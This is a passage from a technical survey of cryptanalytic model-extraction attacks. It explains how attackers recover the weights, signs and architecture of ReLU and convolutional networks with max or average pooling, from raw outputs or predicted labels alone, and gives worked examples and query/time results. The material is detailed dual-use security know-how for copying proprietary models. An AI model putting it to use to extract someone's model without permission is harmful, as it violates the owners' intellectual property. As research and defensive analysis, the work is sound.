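Before Chen and colleagues published this method, researchers considered max pooling an obstacle. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* leaves out pooling layers because the attacks it defends against did not handle them. Sun and colleagues, who recovered networks with average pooling, argued that max pooling loses too much information to be reversible and called it "a persistent challenge for future research".

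Max pooling discards most of the values at any single input, but the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct them. All neurons in a channel share the same kernel, so seeing some of them is enough. The attacker can choose inputs that make pooling switch from one neuron to another, and the switch provides an equation for recovering the weights.

### Telling the points apart

A search along a line finds bends of every kind, and the attacker can tell them apart only after measuring their coefficients. With a 5×5 kernel, a ReLU-pooling critical point of the first layer has 25 non-zero coefficients. A tie between neurons in a 2×2 window has 30 if they are horizontal or vertical neighbours, and 34 if they are diagonal neighbours. Chen and colleagues treat a point with more than 50 non-zero coefficients, twice the size of the kernel, as the critical point of a fully connected neuron.

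In deeper layers, inactive neurons in the previous layer leave some coefficients unknown, which makes the count unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the known coefficients with every position the kernel could occupy. Suppose a kernel has three weights, the layer has six inputs, and the attacker recovers (0, ?, −1, 3, 0, 0) at a ReLU-pooling critical point. The kernel must cover positions 3 and 4 but not 1, 5 or 6, so it covers positions 2 to 4, and its weights are (?, −1, 3).

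Suppose another neuron gives (0, 0, 0, 4, −2, ?). By the same reasoning, the kernel covers positions 4 to 6 and has weights (4, −2, ?). Both results include the middle weight, so the attacker can put them on the same scale and merge them into (4, −2, 6). Signatures from any two neurons that share a kernel can fill each other's gaps this way, whereas in a fully connected network the signatures must come from the same neuron.

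A kernel with a zero weight would break these patterns, but trained weights are almost never exactly zero. Overlapping windows cause a different problem, because one neuron can be in two ties at once and produce a mixture of two differences. The attacker discards these mixtures because they fit no pair of kernel positions.

### Sign and bias from one point

The equations from ties don't determine the kernel's sign, because (−2, 1) satisfies them as well as (2, −1) does. They don't determine the bias either. A single ReLU-pooling critical point can provide both the sign and the bias.

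At (0.25, 1, 6), u is zero. If the kernel is (2, −1), the weighted sum of the inputs is 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, so the bias must be 0.5. Then v is −3.5, which is consistent with the visible bend in u. If the kernel is (−2, 1), the bias must be −0.5 and v is 3.5. Pooling would then have selected v and hidden the bend, so this sign is wrong.

A larger window lets the attacker find the sign from a tie alone. The two tied neurons must be larger than the others in the window, but if the sign were reversed, they would be smaller than the others. Either way, the attacker needs only a direct comparison, whereas the neuron wiggle in fully connected layers needs a vote over many noisy tests. Chen and colleagues still use the wiggle for the fully connected layers after the convolutional ones.

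Because ReLU-pooling critical points can be rare, Chen and colleagues also search for them deliberately. By this stage they know the kernel and its sign, and they assume that the bias is small, as it usually is when a network's inputs are normalised. They use an optimisation program to search for an input at which one neuron's weighted sum is close to zero, the other neurons in its window are far below zero, and as many neurons as possible in other windows are positive. They then query the network around that input to find the exact bend.

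In the example, (0.5, 1, 6) would be a suitable starting point. Without the bias, the sum for u is zero there and the sum for v is −4. Querying smaller values of x₁ locates the bend at x₁ = 0.25, which gives the bias of 0.5.

Sometimes there is no such bend. All neurons in a channel have the same weights, so if one is almost always active, the others probably are too. Ties still occur, so the attacker can recover the kernel and its sign. The missing bias also matters less. If u and v were always active, it would only add 0.5 to the pooled value, and the next layer could absorb that constant, at least in a network without padding. Chen and colleagues propose recovering the bias from deeper layers if the targeted search fails.

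### What the attack recovered

Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on networks with one to three convolutional layers, all with 2×2 pooling windows. The attacker had the same generous access as in the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, including raw outputs and a known architecture. The modern LeNet-5 in the table replaces the original's activation function with ReLU and its average pooling with max pooling. The reduced version keeps the same convolutional layers but replaces the two hidden fully connected layers, which have 120 and 84 neurons, with one layer of 20.

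| Network and training data | Part recovered | Parameters recovered | Queries | Time | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, random data | convolutional layer | 10 | 1,000 (2⁹·⁹⁸) | 1 second | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Two convolutional layers, MNIST | convolutional layers | 52 | 34,000 | 1 minute | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Three convolutional layers, MNIST | convolutional layers | 78 | 122,000 | 7 minutes | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
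| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | convolutional layers | 196 | 340,000 | 33 minutes | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Modern LeNet-5, MNIST | convolutional layers | 2,572 | 164 million | 42 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reduced LeNet-5, MNIST | whole network | about 10,800 | 211 million (2²⁷·⁶⁵) | 47 hours | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Modern LeNet-5, MNIST | convolutional layers and 93.33% of the weights in the first fully connected layer | about 47,000 | 166 million (2²⁷·³¹) | 100 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

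All of these attacks are end to end in that each layer's recovery builds on the attacker's own results for earlier layers. This makes them stronger evidence than the third-layer result of Foerster and colleagues that Chen and colleagues list for comparison, which assumes that the earlier layers are correct. But only the attack on the reduced LeNet-5 produced a complete working copy, whose output differs from the original's by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

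In the attack on the reduced LeNet-5, errors grew slowly from layer to layer. The bound on the output error rose fiftyfold over the whole network, from about 4 × 10⁻⁹ after the first layer to 2 × 10⁻⁷ after the fourth.

For the full LeNet-5, the missing weights belong to neurons that are almost always on or almost always off. Since 93.33% is 112 out of 120, the attack probably missed eight whole neurons. It also stopped before the second fully connected layer and the output layer. Chen and colleagues suggest that Ito, Miura and Todo's method for handling always-on neurons could complete a functionally equivalent copy, but they did not carry this out.

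The number of queries rises much faster than the number of parameters. Recovering the network with one convolutional layer took about 100 queries per parameter, while recovering LeNet-5's convolutional layers took about 64,000 per parameter. This is partly because each of the 16 kernels in LeNet-5's second layer reads six channels and so has 150 weights. The attacker needs more than 2,400 usable ties for that layer alone and has to measure many other points to find them.

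Query counts also depend on the implementation. Liu and colleagues, who studied unknown architectures, ran the attack on a network with two convolutional layers and needed about 1.5 million queries to recover all its parameters. Chen and colleagues reported 34,000 queries for the convolutional part of a network of this kind, although the two counts may not cover the same layers.

### Max pooling as a wider ReLU

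Chen and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026. Three weeks later, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues posted an attack on the same problem, *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, which treats max pooling geometrically, as a natural extension of ReLU. A ReLU computes max(z, 0), and the window in the example computes max(u, v, 0). Both have a boundary wherever two candidates tie for the largest value, and at a ReLU boundary one of those candidates is the constant zero.

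The connection is easy to see from the identity

max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v).

Near a tie, the network behaves as if it had an extra ReLU neuron that computes u − v. In the example, this neuron has weights (2, −3, 1) and no bias. Liu and colleagues also use ties, which reveal the difference between two convolutional neurons. They work out how far one patch is shifted from the other, then use this shift to reconstruct the kernel.

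The identity also lets anyone rewrite max pooling as additional ReLU layers, which turns a convolutional network into an ordinary fully connected one, so in principle convolutional networks need no special method. But finding the largest of four values takes two rounds of pairwise comparisons, so a convolutional layer with 2×2 pooling becomes three ReLU layers. The resulting network is very large, and most of its weights are zero. Liu and colleagues report that their method is significantly more efficient than a naive reduction to such a network.

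Much of the saving comes from receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and it grows with depth. In LeNet-5, it is 5×5 pixels for a neuron in the first convolutional layer, up to 14×14 in the second, and the whole 32×32 image for a fully connected neuron. If the gradient changes at pixels 12 columns apart, the boundary cannot come from the first layer, even from a tie between neighbouring neurons. Liu and colleagues use this kind of analysis to filter out noise and locate critical points. Fully connected networks lack this clue, so attacks on them need the slower tests described in the previous section.

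They tested the method on a compact CIFAR-10 network modeled on VGG, a family of image classifiers that stack many convolutional layers with small kernels. They report that the method extracted weights accurately and assigned critical points to the correct convolutional layers. The team studying unknown architectures describes this result as extraction "layer by layer", which it elsewhere contrasts with end-to-end attacks. The result is therefore safer to read as evidence that individual layers can be recovered than as a complete attack comparable to the one on the reduced LeNet-5.

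Both attacks need numerical outputs to measure how the slope changes at a tie. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) addresses max pooling when attackers see only the predicted label.

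## Can the pieces reveal an unknown architecture?

Nearly all the attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the number of layers, their types and their sizes, and therefore where to cut. The attacker uses this knowledge throughout, for example to decide how many groups of signatures to keep. Owners often keep the architecture secret, but an attacker can infer much of it from the boundaries.

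### Counting boundaries

Rolnick and Körding find the width of a fully connected network's first layer by counting the boundaries that are complete hyperplanes, since first-layer boundaries are flat and deeper ones usually bend. They fit a hyperplane to the boundary around each critical point, then query the network at distant places on that hyperplane. If the output has a kink at all of them, the boundary belongs to a first-layer neuron.

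Bends also show the order of the neurons. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron. If neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. Rolnick and Körding proved this for almost all fully connected ReLU networks in which every change of state is visible in the output.

The earlier example used the neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) and g = ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 3). Suppose g's layer also contains k = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 1), and the network outputs g + k. The boundaries of h₁ and h₂ cross at (2/7, 6/7) and both continue straight, so these neurons share a layer. The boundary of g meets that of h₁ at (8/7, 3/7). There, g's boundary turns from the line 6x₁ + 5x₂ = 9 to the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 3, while h₁'s continues straight, so g is deeper. The neuron k has no boundary because its input to the ReLU is always at least 1, so the attacker concludes that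 the network has a layer of two neurons followed by a layer of one.

The second layer has two neurons, but k is always on, so it has no boundary. Counting therefore gives the number of neurons that switch, which may be smaller than the number in the original design.

Without k, the error in the count would be worse. The output would be constant wherever g is inactive, so h₁'s boundary would be visible only where x₁ is greater than 8/7 and would fail the test for a complete hyperplane, even though h₁ is in the first layer. This is less likely in a wide network, where some neuron in the next layer is usually active.

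Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries needed for the first layer to grow as d₀N log d₁, where d₀ is the number of inputs, N the number of hidden neurons and d₁ the width of the first layer. About log d₁ random lines are enough to hit every first-layer boundary, each line crosses on the order of N boundaries, and fitting a hyperplane at each crossing takes on the order of d₀ queries.

Their first-layer experiments stopped once the search had found the desired number of neurons, so they did not test how an attacker would know when to stop. An attacker who doesn't know the width could continue until new lines cross only boundaries already found, but might still miss a neuron that rarely switches, which is a serious problem in deep layers. The hard-label attack by Carlini and colleagues assumes a known architecture, but it sorts dual points into one cluster per neuron, so counting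 the clusters would give the width. In their CIFAR-10 network, a few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, while later layers could require millions. An attacker who stopped after a few thousand would underestimate the later widths.

Missing a few neurons may do little harm. Ito and colleagues copy networks with layers of 16 neurons and recover every neuron except dead and almost-dead ones. Their copies agree with the originals on more than 98% of random test inputs.

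### Different architectures for the same function

Even unlimited queries can't always identify the original architecture. ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, so a designer could insert a layer that copies h₁ and h₂ without changing any output. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that two ReLU networks can compute the same function with entirely different architectures and weights. It also gives a complete set of rules for converting one such network into another, leaving aside degenerate networks. Some of these rules change three or more layers at once.

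Rolnick and Körding's theorem avoids this ambiguity by excluding exceptional choices of weights and requiring the boundaries of connected neurons to meet. Without such conditions, the attacker can only aim for an architecture that reproduces the function. Extraction attacks already apply this standard to weights.

### Patterns of zeros

Counting boundaries describes a convolutional layer poorly because it gives the number of neurons, while the attacker wants to know the number and size of the kernels they share. The first layer of LeNet-5, for example, has 4,704 neurons that come from six 5×5 kernels. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't account for shared weights and doesn't apply to pooling layers.

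In September 2026, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Navigating the Deep*, published the first method for recovering the architecture of convolutional layers. It uses the vectors that existing attacks calculate at each critical point, before they group the points or determine any signs. The positions of the zeros in these vectors reveal much of the architecture.

Take a 4×4 input and a 2×2 kernel with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. The attacker arranges each recovered vector as a 4×4 grid, with one entry per pixel. A neuron's own ReLU bend and a max-pooling tie between horizontal neighbours give these two grids:

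```
ReLU bend          Horizontal tie

0  1  2  0         1  1 -2  0
0  3  4  0         3  1 -4  0
0  0  0  0         0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0         0  0  0  0
```

The ReLU bend has 4 non-zero entries. The tie has 6 because the two neurons' patches overlap in one column. For a fully connected neuron, all 16 entries would normally be non-zero. Liu and colleagues draw the smallest rectangular box around the non-zero entries. The box is 2×2 for the ReLU bend, 2×3 for the tie and 4×4 for the fully connected neuron.

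If all convolutional layers come before the fully connected ones, a box smaller than the whole input shows that the layer is convolutional. A box covering the whole input does not by itself show that the layer is fully connected, because an attacker working on a convolutional layer also finds critical points from later fully connected layers.

The kernel size is the side length of a ReLU bend's box, or the shorter side of the box for a horizontal or vertical tie, and both are 2 here. A diagonal tie has 7 non-zero entries in a 3×3 box with two empty corners, so the attacker uses the shortest unbroken run of non-zero entries along a side of the box, which is again 2. If the search finds only ties, the attacker takes the kernel size that most of them give.

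The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. The boxes' starting rows and columns differ by multiples of the stride, so the attacker takes the smallest non-zero difference as the stride. With too few points, the attacker can overestimate it. If they found only boxes starting in columns 1 and 3 of the example, they would conclude that the stride is 2, although it is 1.

These rules can fail on critical points from deeper convolutional layers. Such points usually have larger boxes because receptive fields grow with depth, but some boxes can still have a plausible size. Liu and colleagues therefore also check whether the weights inside a box match those at other points.

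### Matching values

The attacker groups the vectors by the ratios between their weights. The number of groups is the number of output channels, and therefore the number of kernels in the layer. For ties, only the part outside the overlap is useful.

The same comparison detects zero padding. Suppose a 3×3 kernel has rows a b c, d e f and g h i. If its patch extends one column past the left edge of the image, the attacker recovers only the columns (b, e, h) and (c, f, i). The recovered right column matches a complete kernel's right column up to a factor, but the recovered left column does not match the complete kernel's left column, (a, d, g). One confirmed cut-off kernel shows that the layer uses padding. If they find none, Liu and colleagues conclude that the layer doesn't use padding, so a search that misses the edges of the image can give the wrong answer.

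### Reading the pooling layer

Any tie means the layer uses max pooling. Two neurons in a p×p window are at most p − 1 positions apart in either direction, so the largest separation among the recovered ties gives p. In the example, the tied patches start one column apart, which corresponds to a 2×2 window. Ties with the largest separation span a whole window, so their starting points show where windows begin. The smallest gap between these starting points, divided by the convolution's stride, gives the pooling stride.

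Average pooling produces no ties, so the attacker can identify it only from the next layer. They first ignore the pooling and calculate the next layer's weights on the unpooled values. Suppose the windows are 2×2 and the next layer gives two horizontally neighbouring pooled values the weights 8 and −4. Averaging divides each weight equally among the four positions in its window, so the attacker sees two rows of 2, 2, −1, −1.

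The width of these constant blocks gives the window size. Zeros between the blocks mean the pooling stride is larger than the window. Where windows overlap, their values add up. If there are no repeated blocks, the layer has no pooling.

### Why labels are enough

These rules also work when the attacker sees only labels, although the search is different. The attacker calculates the vectors at dual points instead of the critical points used with raw outputs. Both methods give the same vector up to an unknown factor, which leaves zeros at zero and doesn't affect ratios between weights.

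### What the tests covered

Liu and colleagues combined their method with the raw-output attack by Chen and colleagues and with the label-only attack in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. They tested it on a network with two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer, and on a variant of LeNet-5 with two convolutional layers and two hidden fully connected layers. They recovered each architecture exactly, both from raw outputs and from labels alone, and then recovered the weights as accurately as the original attacks did.

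For the smaller network with raw outputs, the architecture phase took about 214,000 of the 1.5 million queries and 17 of the 159 seconds. Almost none of these queries are extra, because the attacker needs the same vectors to recover the weights.

However, all the convolutional layers in these networks had 5×5 kernels, a stride of 1, no padding and 2×2 max pooling, so someone who always guessed those settings would have got everything right except the number of channels. Liu and colleagues therefore built a more varied network, trained it on MNIST digits enlarged to 32×32 pixels, and attacked it using raw outputs and 700 critical points per layer.

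| Convolutional layer | Kernel size | Stride | Padding | Output channels | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 1 | yes | 1 | none |
| 2 | 5×5 | 1 | yes | 2 | average, 2×2 window, stride 2 |
| 3 | 3×3 | 2 | no | 3 | max, 3×3 window, stride 2 |

The method recovered every entry in the table correctly. This is better evidence that the rules work, although a single network with at most three kernels per layer is an easy test of grouping.

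Liu and colleagues rely on other methods for the fully connected layers and describe width recovery as settled, which seems too strong. The papers they cite for this include the hard-label attack by Carlini and colleagues, which assumes known widths, and *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021), whose algorithm covers shallow networks and requires the layer widths to meet certain conditions. They also cite a 2026 paper by Shen and colleagues on extracting networks without a known architecture.

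### Where the rules stop working

The method depends on accurate vectors. If an error put a false non-zero entry in the fourth column of the ReLU-bend grid, the box would grow from 2×2 to 2×3. A vote on the kernel size can tolerate a few such errors, but the stride comes from the smallest gap and the pooling window from the largest separation, so a single bad vector that passes the filters could change either. Liu and colleagues assume 64-bit arithmetic, so Qaiss and colleagues' objection that these attacks need high precision applies here too.

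Mistakes also carry over to later layers, because a missed channel or the wrong padding would give the next layer's calculated inputs the wrong shape.

Liu and colleagues' rules cover only square kernels, two padding modes, and max, average or no pooling. A 2×3 kernel would produce a 2×3 box at a ReLU bend, just like a horizontal tie from a 2×2 kernel. An attacker could tell them apart because the weights of a tie add up to zero, but the rules for kernel size don't cover rectangular kernels. A dilated 3×3 kernel, which skips every other pixel, would have nine non-zero entries spread over a 5×5 box. The method would reject its ReLU bends because it requires a filled square. Someone looking at the grid could easily recognise the pattern, so new rules could probably cover such kernels. The method also assumes ReLU throughout, although attackers can identify some other activation functions.

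Residual connections are harder to spot. Two successive 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 1 let a neuron depend on up to a 5×5 patch of the block's input. A residual connection adds the pixel at the centre of that patch, so the patch's outline stays the same. Only the values change, and they would generally not fit a plain chain of layers. An attacker who assumed such a chain might discard these points as belonging to a deeper layer.

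Rolnick and Körding outline a way to handle skip connections in fully connected networks. The attacker allows for a weight between neurons in any two layers, then works backwards from the nearest earlier layer, subtracting the effect of the paths already found. They did not test this method, which would greatly increase the number of possible connections to check.

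## What can be done when only the predicted label is returned?

With raw outputs, the attacker finds slopes by subtracting one output from another. The attacker can't do this with labels, but can still map the border between two labels, where the two highest class scores are equal. Every score is affine inside a linear region, so the border is flat there and usually bends where it crosses into another region. Carlini and colleagues use these bends, called dual points, in place of critical points.

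### Following the label border

In the yes/no version of the two-neuron network, f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1, the answer is "yes" where f is positive. The attacker starts with one input that gets "yes" and one that gets "no", then repeatedly halves the interval between them to find the border, say at (0, −1). The attacker then moves 0.1 to the right and searches straight up, finding the border again 0.3 higher. The border therefore follows the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 1, and the coefficients (3, −1) give its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. If the network has more input coordinates, the attacker repeats the measurement for each additional one.

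The attacker then extends the line. At (0.5, 0.5) the answer still changes from one side of the line to the other, but at (1, 2) it is "yes" on both sides, so the border must bend between these points. By repeatedly halving the segment between them, the attacker locates the bend, which is the dual point, at (4/7, 5/7). Past the bend, the attacker finds the border again at (1, 0.8) and measures its new piece, −x₁ + 5x₂ = 3.

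In a network with 3,072 inputs, measuring both pieces at one dual point takes about 300,000 queries if each search takes 50 halvings, compared with about 12,000 to measure a critical point from raw outputs.

### From two flat pieces to a signature

Each of the two normals has its own unknown scale, because equations such as 3x₁ − x₂ = 1 and 30x₁ − 10x₂ = 10 describe the same line. Subtracting the normals therefore does not give the neuron's weights. The attacker knows only that the weights are some combination of the two normals. A second dual point of the same neuron restricts the combination further.

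Suppose a network has three inputs and a first-layer neuron with weights (1, 2, 1). At one dual point the normals are (1, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 2). In every combination of these, the second entry is twice the third. At another dual point the normals are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and in every combination the second entry is twice the first. Only multiples of (1, 2, 1) meet both conditions, so (1, 2, 1) is the neuron's signature. The neuron's sum is zero at both points, which gives the bias.

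*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* uses this form of the calculation. Carlini and colleagues describe the same geometry through the places where flat pieces meet. With three inputs, two pieces meet in a line that lies in the neuron's boundary, and two such lines determine the boundary.

The calculation also helps sort dual points by neuron. With four or more inputs, the normals from two different neurons usually share no combination. With three inputs they always share one, so the attacker must also check that a single plane passes through both points. In deeper layers, the attacker first uses the recovered layers to convert the normals into weights on the current layer's inputs.

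The neuron wiggle can't be used to recover signs here because it compares changes in the raw output. Carlini and colleagues compare distances instead. From a dual point, they follow the border in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches and bends it again. On the target neuron's active side, its output changes too, so the later neurons' sums tend to change faster and the next bend tends to come sooner. The expected ratio of speeds was about 1.4, and the measured ratio was about 1.2. Single comparisons are often wrong, so the attacker takes the majority result of many. If 55% of comparisons are right, about 1,000 of them give 99% confidence.

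### From four neurons to 832

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first of these label-only attacks at the Asiacrypt conference in 2024. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, the attack needs a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time, because it tries every combination of signs. It handles only yes/no classifiers, and the largest networks in the experiments had four hidden neurons, as in a 1024-2-2-1 network.

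In 2025, Carlini and colleagues attacked a 3072-256-256-256-64-10 network with about 935,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They recovered weights in the hidden layers, usually to 18 or more binary digits, and found the correct signs of all 832 hidden neurons. On a 256-core machine, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours.

This experiment tested the attack's parts using some information that labels alone did not supply. Each layer's test assumed the earlier layers were exactly right. The team calculated the normals from the network's own weights, which a real attacker doesn't have, and left the sorting of dual points out of the running time. They estimated that sorting a million points by comparing every pair would take weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* gives a far higher estimate of about 94 years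 for the first layer with only 100,000 points, based on timing a small sample.

The claim that the attack runs in polynomial time rests on a complexity argument. Each step takes a number of operations polynomial in the number of neurons, provided that the attacker can find enough dual points. The experiments support the correctness of the steps but do not measure the resources a whole attack needs.

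### The output layer

The output layer has no ReLUs and so no boundaries of its own, and Carlini and colleagues did not recover it. But every border point gives a linear equation for its weights. If classes i and j tie at a point where the last hidden layer outputs h, then

(vᵢ − vⱼ)·h + cᵢ − cⱼ = 0,

where v and c are the classes' weights and biases. Labels reveal only the differences between classes, up to a common positive factor, but a copy needs nothing more to predict the same labels.

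Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025), in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, give a method for recovering the output layer and faster methods for layers narrower than the one before. They applied these methods to networks trained on CIFAR-10. They argue that recovering the output layer takes polynomial time and polynomially many queries, so the complete attack is polynomial if the rest of it is.

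### Is the cost really polynomial?

In the two-neuron example, h₂ is active everywhere on the label border, so it has no dual points and labels cannot fully reveal it. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object more broadly that the polynomial argument assumes the attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. This is reasonable if all neurons switch fairly often, but deep networks contain neurons that rarely do. If a neuron leaves its usual state with probability ε on a random input, an attacker who makes far fewer than 1/ε queries will probably not see it switch.

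They tested this on five networks trained on MNIST and five trained on Fashion-MNIST, each with 20 layers of weights and 256 neurons per hidden layer. In each layer they found the neuron least likely to be active and the one least likely to be inactive. Both probabilities fell roughly exponentially with depth. They also collected a million dual points and found that the number belonging to each neuron was proportional to how often it switched. Recovering every neuron would therefore take exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper, and no number of queries is enough if a neuron never switches.

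An attacker can safely leave out a neuron that is always off, but leaving out one that is always on distorts the recovered next layer. The always-on neuron's output varies with the input and is usually correlated with the outputs of some of its neighbours, so in solving the equations the attacker wrongly assigns part of its effect to those neighbours. Ito and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting angle between the true and recovered signatures. The limit is zero only in special cases, such as when the effects of these correlations exactly cancel, and they see no reason for a trained network to meet such conditions.

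In their experiments, they left out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer and recovered signatures in the tenth. The limit closely matched the actual error. The error fell at first as they used more dual points, then levelled off. Wider networks had smaller errors, but an attacker cannot choose the width.

Ito and colleagues found the exponential scaling in experiments and did not prove a lower bound that applies to every attack. Their networks all started training with zero biases, and they drew the test inputs from a Gaussian distribution. A targeted search might make some of these neurons switch sooner. But the objection still undermines the claim that exact recovery is always polynomial, because that claim depends on an assumption about trained networks that fails in their experiments.

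### Recovering a neuron through the next layer

Ito and colleagues also offer a remedy they call cross-layer extraction. An always-on neuron is linear in its inputs, so the attacker can recover its effect from the next layer without seeing it switch.

The two-neuron example shows how this works, with the output taking the place of the next layer. Suppose the attacker knows h₁ but has missed h₂. They include the inputs themselves in the equation for the border:

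a·h₁ + p·x₁ + q·x₂ + c = 0.

Only the ratios matter, so c can be set to 1. At the border points (0, −1) and (1/3, 0), h₁ is zero, and the equation gives q = 1 and p = −3. Substituting these values at (1, 0.8), where h₁ is 0.6, gives a = 2. The copy computes 2h₁ − 3x₁ + x₂ + 1, which contains h₂'s weights but not its ReLU. It still gives the right label everywhere because the copy and the original are both positive wherever h₂ is inactive.

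In a deep network, the attacker uses dual points of neurons in the next layer. If the current layer has one always-on neuron, these points give its signature. If it has several, each next-layer neuron reveals only a weighted sum of their weights. With as many independent sums as always-on neurons, the attacker can reproduce their combined effect without separating them, by using the sums as the weights of neurons without ReLUs in the copy.

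Sorting becomes harder because comparing two dual points is no longer a reliable test of whether they belong together. In tests on MNIST networks, three points were enough in layers of 128 or 256 neurons, and four in layers of 64. Searching all triples of n points takes time proportional to n³, which is slower than searching pairs but still polynomial. Ito and colleagues then recovered the combined effect of 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons in the fourth layers of three networks. The angle between the recovered and true directions was about 10⁻⁸.

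These tests used dual points without measurement noise and did not extract a whole network. The method also does not guarantee an exactly equivalent copy. If the attacker treats n neurons as always on and m as always off, and each leaves that state with probability at most ε, the copy is right with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. With 20 such neurons and ε of one in a million, it is right on at least 99.998% of inputs from the same distribution. This largely answers the objection, since an attacker who accepts rare errors no longer has to wait for every neuron to switch.

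### Sorting dual points faster

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sorts dual points by neuron with much less work. To check whether two points share a neuron, Carlini and colleagues' test compares about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs, while one of the new tests needs only the four normals.

The other test calculates an approximate signature from each dual point and compares these signatures. To calculate one, it takes one normal and removes the part that points along the other normal. For the earlier normals (3, 4, 2) and (1, 0, 0), this leaves (0, 4, 2), which is 24 degrees from the true direction (1, 2, 1). The approximation improves in wide layers, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If the weights are random, the expected error (one minus the cosine of the angle) is at most 1/d for a neuron with d inputs. This test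 sorted 2,000 dual points in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original method.

On the 3072-input network, the attack recovered all 256 signatures in the first layer in 6.4 hours and 238 in the second in 4.2 hours. The reported seven million queries are only about 70 per dual point because the attack again took the normals from the network's weights. For the smaller networks in the following table, it used labels to measure everything it needed to recover the signatures.

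| Network | Part recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-64-64-64-64-10, MNIST | signatures in layer 1 | 21 million | 3 minutes |
| same network | signatures in layer 2 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| same network | 26 of 64 signatures in layer 3 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours |
| Two convolutional layers with max pooling | convolutional layers | 340 million | 1.5 hours |
| LeNet-5 with max pooling | convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |

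For the fully connected network, each test assumed the earlier layers were known, because the border-walking method had given some wrong signs in deep layers. The attacks on convolutional networks used their own results from earlier layers.

### Convolution and pooling

Average pooling is the easier case because it is linear, so it creates no extra bends. Sun and colleagues report recovering convolutional networks from labels with a relative error of at most about five parts in a million. They also made the attack up to 600 times faster, partly by exploiting the weights neurons share. Recovering the second convolutional layer of LeNet-5 still took 191 hours and about 5.4 billion queries.

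*End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks...* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extracts complete networks with average pooling. The copies gave the same labels as the originals in every test on one- and two-dimensional versions of MNIST and on colour images from CIFAR-10, though this does not prove that they match on all inputs. The attacker must know the architecture, and the attack assumes that the right solution stays among the candidates it keeps while searching. Some of the original networks carried a watermark, a behaviour that owners train into a model so that they can recognise copies, and it survived extraction.

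Max pooling makes the attack harder because it hides many neurons' changes of state. But ties within a pooling window also bend the label border, so the attacker can find dual points there. In the algebraic attack, the zeros in an approximate signature show which neurons are involved. The attacker can then combine points from all over the image into one set of equations for the shared kernel.

Recovering the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from labels alone took about 13 times as many queries as Chen and colleagues' attack with raw outputs, but the largest weight error was smaller, about 10⁻¹¹ compared with 6 × 10⁻⁹. The test did not include the fully connected layers.

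### Signs from angles

Walking along the border works less well in deeper networks. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 52% to 57% of the walk's votes were right on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. Many dual points gave no vote because the walk kept running into neurons in layers the attacker already knew.

Their alternative needs only the two normals at a dual point. On the active side, the border's normal includes the target neuron's own contribution, which makes it longer on average. The normals' lengths can't be recovered from labels, so the method compares their angles to the signature instead. The true normals differ only along the neuron's weights, so the longer one lies closer to the line of the signature, pointing forwards or backwards. In the three-input example, the normal (1, 0, 0) on the inactive side is 66 degrees from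 the signature (1, 2, 1), while (3, 4, 2) on the active side is about 10 degrees from it. The comparison can fail at a single point if the target's contribution partly cancels the others', so this method also takes a vote across dual points.

About 70% of the votes in deep layers were right. Tang and colleagues used the most confident votes to simplify a system of linear equations for the remaining signs, much as Liu and colleagues did with raw outputs. This recovered all 512 signs in the CIFAR-10 network and all 320 in an MNIST network. When they combined the equations with border-walking instead, they recovered 469 and 296 signs, and correcting the errors by trial could have taken up to 2⁵² and 2⁸² guesses, respectively.

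The new calculation takes polynomial time, but its perfect accuracy has been shown only in experiments on two networks. Both experiments assumed that the attacker already had the earlier layers and the current signatures. The MNIST experiment used about 440 million real label queries, while the CIFAR-10 query count is an estimate.

Ito and colleagues developed a similar method in 2026. It compares the same angles but corrects for the way earlier layers stretch some directions and for neurons with similar weights. It needs no further queries because it reuses the dual points collected for the signatures. With 50 dual points per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in the later layers of an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, while border-walking found 337 from the same points. A further check corrected the four remaining errors. This test also used exact signatures and earlier-layer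 weights.

### A complete attack from labels

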